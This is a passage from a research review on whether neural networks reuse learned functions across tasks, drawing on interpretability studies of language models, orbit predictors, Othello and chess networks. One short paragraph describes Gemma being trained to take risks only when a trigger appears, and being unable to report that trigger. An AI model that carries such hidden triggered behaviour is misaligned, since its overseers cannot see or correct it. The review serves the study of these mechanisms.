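| Same tasks | GPT-2 XL | Attention heads | Top 10 | 0 of 10 |
| de Varda and colleagues, digits and English | 13 language models | Internal units | Top 1% | J = 0.145 |

Counting the attention heads that two tasks share can overstate their overlap, because the tasks may rely on different weights within the same head. A head in GPT-2 Medium has about 260,000 weights. If a network contains several interchangeable versions of a function, counting shared weights instead can understate the overlap, because the masks used to identify each task's weights may select different versions.

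Studies of the same models can also report different amounts of sharing because they include different numbers of neurons in each circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the circuits for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap was highest for a small set of top-ranked neurons and fell as the researchers included less important ones.

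Comparing only the most important heads can also miss sharing. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for the name task were entirely different from the ten for the colour task. But Merullo and colleagues found that five heads from the name circuit behaved the same way in the colour task. Larger models have more routes from input to output, so each task may depend mainly on a different route. The comparison could therefore show less overlap in a larger model even if its heads were just as general. Larger models also have more room for separate copies of the same function, so a fall in overlap with size has at least two possible explanations.

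Whether tasks share components also depends on the type of network and the tasks themselves. In the double-addition test, each pair of numbers entered through its own input units, so to reuse one adder the network had to learn to route both pairs to it. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, and its attention heads can fetch a word from anywhere in the prompt. This makes it easy to reuse a copying operation for names and colours, but it doesn't help when one operation needs the result of another. Csordás and colleagues point out that a transformer could use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, but not for both steps of a × b × c, because the second multiplication has to happen in a later layer.

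The best evidence for sharing therefore concerns simple operations, such as detecting a repeated word or copying one into the answer. Predicting what Ann would buy and answering as Ann would probably share these components even if the network had a separate model of her for each task. To find out whether it uses the same model, researchers would need to compare the overlap between these two tasks with the overlap between each of them and a third task that has similar prompts and answers but doesn't depend on Ann, such as saying whether the shop has the item in stock.

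## Whether fine-tuning builds on functions already learned

The networks in the previous section mostly learned all their tasks in one training run. Experiments on language models suggest that when fine-tuning adds a new task, the network often builds on functions it already has. The main counterexample is a network that predicts the orbits of planets accurately but fails when researchers fine-tune it to predict the forces behind them.

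### The same circuit before and after

Fine-tuning a language model on arithmetic can make it better at remembering which object is in which box. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, investigated whether the improved models do this with a new circuit or the original one. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". They compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it.

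They first used path patching to find the circuit in Llama-7B, then removed the heads that contributed little, which left 72 attention heads. To test whether these heads were enough, they replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average, which removed any information about the particular prompt. They then repeated the test in the fine-tuned models with the same 72 heads.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
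|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. In the two arithmetic models, the original heads were more accurate on their own than all of Llama-7B, but they did not account for the full improvement. A new search in these models found circuits of 175 heads, which included almost all of the original ones.

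The heads also have the same functions in all four models. The circuit mainly tracks an object's position in the list. Some heads find the position, others pass it to the last token, and a final group retrieves the object at that position. To show this, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a prompt whose answer was the third object, then copied the position heads' outputs into a run on a different list. The model tended to name the third object in the new list.

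The researchers then gave Llama-7B and an arithmetic model the same prompt, and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama-7B with those of the corresponding heads in the arithmetic model. Replacing the outputs of the fetching heads was enough to raise Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy. The rest of Llama-7B could evidently use these outputs, so fine-tuning had improved them without changing their format much.

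This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing function instead of building a copy. It is weaker evidence that a new task reuses the function, because the box task is the same before and after fine-tuning. Arithmetic training may have improved the circuit because solving an expression also requires fetching the right item from the text. But Prakash and colleagues studied only the box task, so it is unclear whether disabling these heads would also harm arithmetic.

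### An old signal with a new effect

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing, often *backtrack*: they break off one line of reasoning, typically with "Wait", and try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, traced part of this behaviour to something that exists before the fine-tuning. They compared a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, the *base model* from which DeepSeek made it. Their method had four steps:

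1. Let the reasoning model work on 300 problems, and mark the places where it backtracks.
2. Give the same text to the base model and record its activations at layer 10.
3. Average the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtract the average over the reasoning text in general. The result is a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.
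4. Add the vector at layer 10 while each model writes, and count how often it produces "wait" or "hmm".

The vector from the base model was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack as a vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The base model therefore already computes a signal that precedes backtracking, and fine-tuning changed what the later layers do in response to it.

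Ward and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. Random noise and vectors from other parts of the reasoning, such as steps of deduction, also produced some extra backtracking, but much less than the backtracking vector did. The backtracking vector also doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait". It seems to represent something more abstract, although the researchers could not determine what. The signal is present at many tokens where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so they suspect it is one of several triggers. They studied only one reasoning model.

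If the base model uses the signal for some other purpose, the reasoning model reuses an existing computation and has learned to use its result in a new way. Ward and colleagues did not identify what, if anything, the base model uses the signal for. To find out, they could remove it from the base model and see which predictions get worse. If none did, the signal would be a by-product that the base model did not use and that fine-tuning put to use.

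### Describing a function after seeing only its outputs

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model fine-tuned on pairs of a function's inputs and outputs could then use the function in new ways. They gave random six-letter names to 19 simple functions on whole numbers, such as x + 14, x divided by 3 and rounded down, and the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each training example was a short Python program that applied one named function to one number, with the result as the answer.

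They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 examples, and about half were of this kind. The rest required the model to compute combinations of functions, such as the sum of two, but used only eight of the 19 functions. No example gave a function's definition or required the model to work backwards from an output.

After this training, GPT-3.5 could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions. It could also find the input that produced a given output, pick the name that matched a definition, and identify a function's output type. In another experiment, it learned functions such as x + 883, whose constants are too large to be common in its training text.

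Fine-tuning probably connected each random name to a function that GPT-3.5 already knew. Learning a new table of inputs and outputs would have let the model fit the training examples, but not define the function. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suggest that the model inverts the new functions using what it learned about inversion in pre-training.

The same pattern appeared with places. The model learned the distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. It then correctly named the hidden city, such as Paris, 56% of the time. When asked which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

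The failures are also informative:

- GPT-3.5 struggled to define more complex functions that multiply x by one number and add another.
- When it had to apply one function to the result of another, it exceeded the baseline by only 6%. For adding and subtracting functions, the figure was 20%. These tests covered the 11 functions for which it had seen no combinations in training.
- In a version without names, each training example used one of two hidden functions. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it was poor at identifying which two functions it had learned, although still better than the baseline.

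To apply one function to another's result, the model had to carry out two steps without written reasoning. As with two-hop questions, the first result may have come too late or in the wrong form for the second step to use. The version without names suggests that a name helps because fine-tuning can link the function to it.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the model did worse. They conclude that it probably identifies the function during fine-tuning rather than working it out from recalled examples when it answers. But they could train GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's service and had no access to its activations, so their evidence comes only from its answers.

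### How much a steering vector explains

Fine-tuning may change little inside a model that passes such tests. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran versions of the function and city experiments on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They found that a LoRA update to one well-chosen layer often worked at least as well as updates to every layer.

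They then measured what this update added to the layer's output, comparing 20 tokens from a training example with 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In nearly every case, the additions lay along the same line whatever the text, so the update was behaving much like a constant steering vector. When they extracted a vector from the update and added it alone, it also worked on the function task, although less reliably.

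Wang and colleagues next left all of Gemma's weights unchanged and trained only a steering vector. For functions and cities, they added the vector only at the tokens of the made-up name. This method did at least as well as LoRA on questions unlike the training examples. They propose that the base model already represents the function or city, and that its circuits use this representation in many tasks. On this account, training only has to find a vector that pushes the activations towards that representation.

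This explanation weakens the claim that fine-tuning teaches a model to reason from scattered evidence, but it supports the case for reuse. One of the functions in Gemma's training was f(x) = 3x + 2. The correct output is 17 for x = 5 and 62 for x = 20, but the vector at the function's name is the same for both, so it cannot contain the outputs. No weight has changed, so weights from pre-training must do the multiplication and addition, while the vector selects what they compute. The function vectors of Todd and colleagues also select what the weights compute, but they come from examples in a prompt instead of from training.

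The vector might still make those weights compute 3x + 2 in a different way than the model normally does. Subtracting the activation for "City 12345" from the activation for "London" gives a vector without any training. This vector also works well in early layers, but the trained vectors are very different from it. Even for the same function, training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced quite different vectors. Different vectors may lead to the same computation, or to different computations with the same result.

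To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could train the vector, then make the model multiply by three incorrectly in ordinary prompts and check whether the function with the made-up name produces the same errors.

A constant vector can change a model's behaviour without selecting a function. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to choose risky options, after which it described itself as inclined to take risks. A vector can change both the choices and the self-description by making a general concept more active. The two behaviours may reuse one representation of risk, but the experiment doesn't require the model to call a function with new inputs.

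A constant change can also be a side effect of narrow training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) proposes that this is a form of overfitting. If every training example has the same subject, the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. The resulting bias might affect unrelated tasks, and an experimenter could mistake that effect for reuse.

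It is unclear how widely the explanation applies. Wang and colleagues could not test it on GPT-3.5. In another of their tasks, Gemma learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A constant vector was enough to produce this conditional behaviour, but neither the vector nor LoRA let the model report that it had a trigger. On reasoning problems, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training one vector at a single layer could produce a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. This agrees with Morris and colleagues' result for their 13-number update.

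### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. For two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would have learned something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all of the variation.

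The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out which law its predictions followed, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including

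F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five did not involve distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. When trained on the same examples, it made predictions that yielded Newton's law in all five samples. The data were therefore enough for a system that already had the right description of the world.

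The five formulas are good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' interpretation that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The samples were random selections from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression can fit a different formula to each selection simply because the predictions are inaccurate.

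### The inductive-bias probe

The force experiment uses a single new task. Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the *inductive-bias probe*, to measure how a network extrapolates across many small tasks. If fine-tuning builds on a representation of the world's state, the network should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state in any task that depends only on that state.

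The test is simplest in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, which is the state φ(x) of a sequence x. The researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction, the two scores are based on

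- the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′), which measures whether the network *respects* the state;
- the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′), which measures whether it *distinguishes* between states.

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always gives the same answer treats inputs with the same state alike but fails to distinguish different states.

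The orbit tasks had answers that were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states. In Othello, a transformer trained on games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but on new tasks it scored only 0.70 for making similar predictions when the board was the same and 0.62 for making different predictions when the boards differed. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on games had not made the network more likely to base its answers to new tasks on the board.

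A second set of Othello results gives a more positive picture. The researchers fine-tuned transformers to answer three questions about the board:

| Question | Accuracy without training on games | Accuracy after training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more pieces? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more pieces in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more pieces along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

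Training on games clearly helped, so fine-tuning built on something the networks had already learned. Vafa and colleagues suggest that this was closer to the set of legal moves, which was all the networks needed to predict, than to the full board. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often had pieces of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. In the probe, networks were also worse at distinguishing between boards that allowed the same moves than between boards that allowed different ones.

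### Kepler instead of Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues found only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

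They therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not accumulate. Each simulation had one planet and a sun of fixed mass. How the network predicted the orbit then depended on how many past positions it could see. If r(t) is the position at time t and the time step Δt is small, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

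where a is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions can use this rule, for which it has to compute the acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

Linear probes supported this account. In networks with two positions, the probes recovered the force from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). In networks with 100 positions, R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The networks with more positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

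Fitting ellipses was therefore a good solution to the task. It would also have been adequate for Vafa and colleagues' network, because their simulations ignored the planets' pull on one another and produced exact ellipses. But Liu and colleagues only read the force from the activations and did not fine-tune their networks to predict it. Their task was also easier, because the masses never varied. No one has yet shown that a network that computes forces while predicting orbits would reuse this computation in a later task.

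*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that adapting a network to a new task can corrupt the physics it has already learned. If so, poor force predictions after fine-tuning would not show that the original network lacked the relevant computation. They would still be evidence against reuse in that fine-tuning run, because the network can't reuse a function that training has overwritten.

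### What separates the successes from the failure

The language models and the orbit network differ in whether their first task required the function. Predicting ordinary text often depends on remembering where things are or doing simple arithmetic, so the language models probably had these functions before fine-tuning. The orbit network could predict its data without computing forces, so it may have had no force computation to reuse. Its failure may therefore be weak evidence about reuse. Fine-tuning Liu and colleagues' two-position network to predict forces would be a fairer test.

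A network can have a function and still fail to select it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. The prompt asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training text, but most of the models' predictions were poor. In the experiments with made-up functions, by contrast, thousands of examples linked each name to one function.

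The new task also has to fit the network's existing inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 received its made-up functions as text and answered in text, so it could use its existing ways of reading numbers and writing answers. The orbit network had only predicted positions by choosing among bins, but in fine-tuning it had to output a force as a continuous number. Csordás and colleagues' networks had a similar difficulty with shared addition.

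None of these experiments varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The language models were also much larger than the orbit network and had learned from far more varied data, which favours shared representations under Zhang, Chen and Chen's theorem. The experiments also used different standards of success. Treutlein and colleagues looked for any performance above a baseline, a test the Othello transformers would easily pass. Vafa and colleagues compared their networks with a system that knows the true state, and GPT-3.5 would probably fall well short of that standard when it has to apply one new function to the result of another.

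## Whether networks use their models of other agents when they act

Most functions in the experiments so far dealt with numbers, objects or places. A function that predicts another agent can help a network act in several ways. The network can imitate the agent by outputting the predicted action as its own. It can respond to the agent, for example by explaining something more simply to a child. It can also plan against an opponent by predicting how they would answer each possible move.

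Imitation takes the least extra computation, because the network's prediction of what a person would do is already its output. To respond or plan, the network has to pass that prediction to another function that chooses the action. A network can predict people accurately without having learned to use its predictions in this way.

### Inferring who wrote a text

For a language model, predicting a writer and imitating one are the same computation. The model gives a probability for each possible next word, and a program that keeps picking words from these probabilities produces text in the writer's manner. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models do this partly by inferring what the writer is like. He makes two claims:

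1. While predicting the next word, language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text, and of the agents it mentions.
2. These representations then influence the text that the model produces, much as a person's state of mind influences what they write.

Andreas illustrates both claims with a made-up encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, without naming the author. The encyclopedia as a whole contains contradictions, but articles by A and B authors do not, so a network can predict the rest of an article better if it infers the author's type from the beginning.

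Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles it produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average activation for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

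The last result shows that the network uses its representation of the author. But with only two sets of statements, "type A" may be little more than a label for statements that tend to occur together. A real person's beliefs are much harder to represent. Andreas finds some signs that GPT-3 can represent them. Given a story in which Pat, a physicist, watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first.

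GPT-3 also made mistakes that no coherent author would make. Given a text by someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, it added that she always made it for them in childhood. Andreas concludes that the inferences are real but unreliable. He also doesn't expect a language model as a whole to have beliefs about the world, because its training text comes from people who disagree. He thinks it represents beliefs only for the agents it is simulating. The Assistant that a chat model plays could be another such agent.

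### Playing as well as the players

Chess offers a more precise test because players have Elo ratings, which measure their strength. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers to predict the next character in records containing only the moves of 16 million games between people. Strong and weak players often move differently in the same position, so a model that estimates their skill can predict their moves better.

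Karvonen trained linear probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. In the larger, 16-layer model, the best probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained network of the same size reached 69.3%, so some of the information was easy to extract from the moves themselves.

He then changed the estimate. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. While the model played against Stockfish, a chess program set to its lowest level, he added the resulting vector to its activations or subtracted it. He repeated this in games that began with 20 random moves. The win rates, with a draw counted as half a win, come from 5,000 games in each condition:

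| Model and start of game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After a random opening, adding the vector made the larger model win 2.6 times as often. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like those of weak players, so the model continues the game at their level. His skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model could therefore play better after a random opening than it usually did. In normal games the improvement was small, perhaps because the average player in the training data, rated 1690, was stronger than the model.

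Subtracting the vector is less informative, because almost any large disturbance makes a network play worse. Karvonen limited the damage by choosing interventions that left at least 98% of moves legal, but a legal move can still be a mistake no human would make. If the vector lowers the model's estimate of the players' skill, the weakened model should make the same kinds of mistakes as low-rated people, which its win rate alone can't show.

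The model may use one chess-playing computation for players of every strength, rather than separate ones for strong and weak players. Its representation of the board is easiest to read in the middle to late layers, and its estimate of skill in the last layer. Karvonen hypothesises that the model works out the board and some possible moves in parallel with estimating the player's skill, and that this estimate then influences which of those moves it chooses.

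Combining two of Karvonen's interventions could help decide between these explanations. He also deleted a piece from the model's internal board without changing the written record of the game. The larger model then chose moves that were legal on the edited board 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the intervention. If this edit worked equally well with the skill vector added and subtracted, strong and weak play would at least share a representation of the board.

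### Tracking what a character believes

To respond well to people, a network often has to distinguish what they believe from what is true. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how language models do this in short stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In the simplest version, neither character sees what the other does, and the model should answer "unknown" if it has no reason to think that a character knows what a container holds.

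The researchers found that Llama-3-70B answers in five steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it came first or second. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup together with the ID of the coffee.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their IDs to the last token.
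4. Attention at the last token finds the drink stored with matching IDs and retrieves its ordering ID, which is "second".
5. The model uses this ID to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Steps 4 and 5 are both *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the model puts one copy of some reference information beside the content it may need later and another at the token where it needs that content. Attention then matches the two copies.

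To test the account, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so that the right answer is "tea". They copied the activation at the last token from this story into the run on the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activation already contained that word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is what the account predicts. The copied activation contained only the instruction to fetch the first drink, and the first drink in the original story was beer. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention.

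This shows in detail how the model retrieves an answer, but the stories are so simple that they hardly require a model of Carla's mind. She believes the cup contains coffee because she put it there, so the same steps would presumably answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" The box-tracking circuit described earlier also relies on the order in which objects appear, so the model may be using a general method for tracking who did what.

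Other stories specify that one character can see the other's actions. If Bob can watch Carla, the model has to add what she does to his beliefs, but not what he does to hers. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another ID for the relation between observer and observed. A further lookback uses this ID to retrieve information about Carla and update what the model represents Bob as believing. This is closer to a model of a human, since its result depends on what Bob could have seen.

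The researchers also suggest why a language model would store information in this way. A model reading a story cannot predict which questions will follow, so a format that many later tasks can use is helpful. This is an argument for reuse, but in their experiments the model only reports beliefs. An experimenter could extend them by asking the model to write a warning to Bob before he drinks from the cup. If changing the model's representation of Bob's belief also changed whether it warned him, the model would be using that representation to decide how to act.

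### A chat model's estimate of its user

A chat model also has to respond to a real person. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found that a prominent open model represents its user's age, gender, level of education and socioeconomic status, which they could read from its activations. Their dashboard displays these estimates during a conversation and lets the user change them, which changes how the model behaves. People who tried it appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased behaviour.

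Since changing the estimates changes the replies, the model probably uses them when it answers. But the intervention might change the replies without acting through the estimates. For example, adding a vector for low education could make any text simpler, whoever it was for.

A language model can also predict what the user will write next, so a carry-over test can use this prediction as a second task. An experimenter could change the model's estimate of the user's age from 40 to 8. If both tasks use the same estimate, the reply should read like an adult explaining something to a child, and the predicted next message should sound like a child wrote it. A vector that only changed the style would make both texts sound childish. If the model has separate estimates, the change might affect only one task.

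### Looking ahead in chess

Planning against an opponent requires predicting what they will do in positions that haven't arisen yet. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such predictions in Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They studied only the network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single pass.

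The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a much smaller network does not. In each puzzle, Leela makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. For each puzzle, they also found a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning first move. They chose changes that made little difference to the smaller network, because these were more likely to affect look-ahead than to affect simple rules of thumb.

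They then patched activations from the changed board into the run on the original, one square at a time. The square on which a piece would land on the *third* move turned out to be unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move, log(p / (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88. If the probability had been 50%, it would fall to

1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%.

For each puzzle, the researchers also recorded the largest effect among squares other than the changed square and the one where the first move lands. These effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to about 37%.

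Two further interventions indicate how the network uses its own next move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Zeroing it would have lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

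Other heads follow the way a particular piece, such as a knight, moves. When the third move was a knight move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the knight heads from reading its landing square, except to represent the move itself. They did the same for bishops and rooks. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. They think these heads probably also have simpler uses. If so, the network reuses what it has learned about how pieces move to work out the consequences of future moves.

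### Whether the opponent's reply matters

The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. In 83% of the puzzles, it was the square the first move had landed on, usually because the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. But it was also unimportant when the two squares were different. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why, and offered two possible explanations.

The first is that the replies were too obvious. The researchers kept only puzzles in which the smaller network gave the opponent's best reply a probability of at least 50%. The reply may often have been the same on both boards, in which case patching its square would have replaced the prediction with an identical one.

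Second, a player who overlooks the opponent's best defence becomes more confident in an attack. The experiment measured how much the winning move's probability fell, so it could have missed the effect of removing a defence.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. The network's own third move (the fifth move overall) affected its first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move overall had a small effect and seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The attention head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves, and this depended on the pattern of landing squares rather than on how far ahead the moves were. This suggests that the network applies one learned mechanism to moves at several points in the future.

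Cruz found no significant direct effect of the opponent's second or fourth moves when they landed on squares where no other move landed, but probes could read both moves from the activations with high accuracy. The network represents the replies, but it is unclear whether it uses them. Cruz notes that it could use them indirectly, and that patching one square at a time can miss information spread over several components.

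He also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Patching the square of the network's next move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network apparently compares its own possible futures, which makes the lack of a similar result for the opponent more noticeable.

A better test would use positions in which an attractive move fails because of one hidden defence. If removing the defence from the activations made the network choose the move, its prediction of the reply would clearly have affected its choice. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with a newer Leela network. In the position it studies most closely, White can give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and another capture 35.8%.

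Lin and colleagues decomposed the network's layers into simpler features and intervened on them to trace their effect on each move. They found that the network's evaluation of the checkmate accounts for which squares an enemy rook defends. They attribute the network's hesitation to its placing too much weight on defensive considerations around a pawn.

This is causal evidence that what an opponent *could* do affects the network's choice. But knowing which squares a rook defends is simpler than predicting which move the opponent *will* make. A network could use this knowledge in a general judgement of whether an attack is safe, without running anything like a model of the opponent.

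### Finding the right move and playing another

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used the original Leela network's output layers to read a choice of move after every layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. The paper calls these *forgotten puzzles* and collects 8,648 of them, otherwise using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues.

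They repeated the earlier experiments on this set. The landing square of the network's next move still had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore still contributing to the right move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the chances of winning also rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move the network chose.

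Late layers seem to override the result in favour of safer play. The right move was usually forcing and often sacrificed a piece, but the network usually chose a quiet move in the end. When the researchers changed activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the intervention could also do harm, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

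In the four-part description of a function call, this is a failure to read the result. The network computes useful information about the future but gives more weight to a habit that works in most positions. Training did not specifically reward the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it preferred the right move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. They infer that such positions had probably never occurred in training.

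The intervention's effect also suggests that the opponent's threats influence the network's choice of move. But the researchers defined threats using a formula from another chess program, and searched for a change in the activations that altered the network's preference for them. Such a change can make the network play more boldly without altering any internal prediction of what the opponent will do.

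### Using one's own policy to predict somebody else

Leela could in principle use its own policy to predict its opponent, because it learns from games against itself. However, the network receives every position from the point of view of the player to move. To predict the reply with the same policy, it would have to flip the board internally and run its layers again, which it can't do within a single pass.

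The agents in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoid this problem by running the policy separately for the other agent. An agent that knows how it would pursue each possible goal can work backwards from its partner's actions. Let π(a | s, g) be the probability that its own policy would choose action a in situation s if it had the goal g. After seeing the partner take actions a₁ to aₜ in situations s₁ to sₜ, the natural guess is the goal that makes the sum

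log π(a₁ | s₁, g) + … + log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

as large as possible. For example, if the agent itself would turn left only to reach a red door, a partner who keeps turning left probably wants to reach it too.

Such an agent reuses its policy by design, and it needs no separate data about how its partner behaves. But it will misread a partner who pursues the same goal in a different way. If the partner turns left out of habit, the agent will still infer that the partner wants the red door.

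*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead gives each agent a model of the others, trained on their actions. The model predicts what another agent will do next, given the current situation and the first agent's action, so it can estimate what the other agent would have done if the first had acted differently. Each agent receives a reward, calculated from these estimates, for influencing others.

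This approach can represent a partner unlike the agent itself, but it has to learn the partner's behaviour from examples. The model helps to calculate a reward during training, and the reward then shapes the policy. An agent could learn from this which actions tend to influence others and later repeat them without using the model. By contrast, an agent that infers its partner's goal and receives it as an input can use that prediction directly when it chooses an action.

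### Predicting well and acting badly

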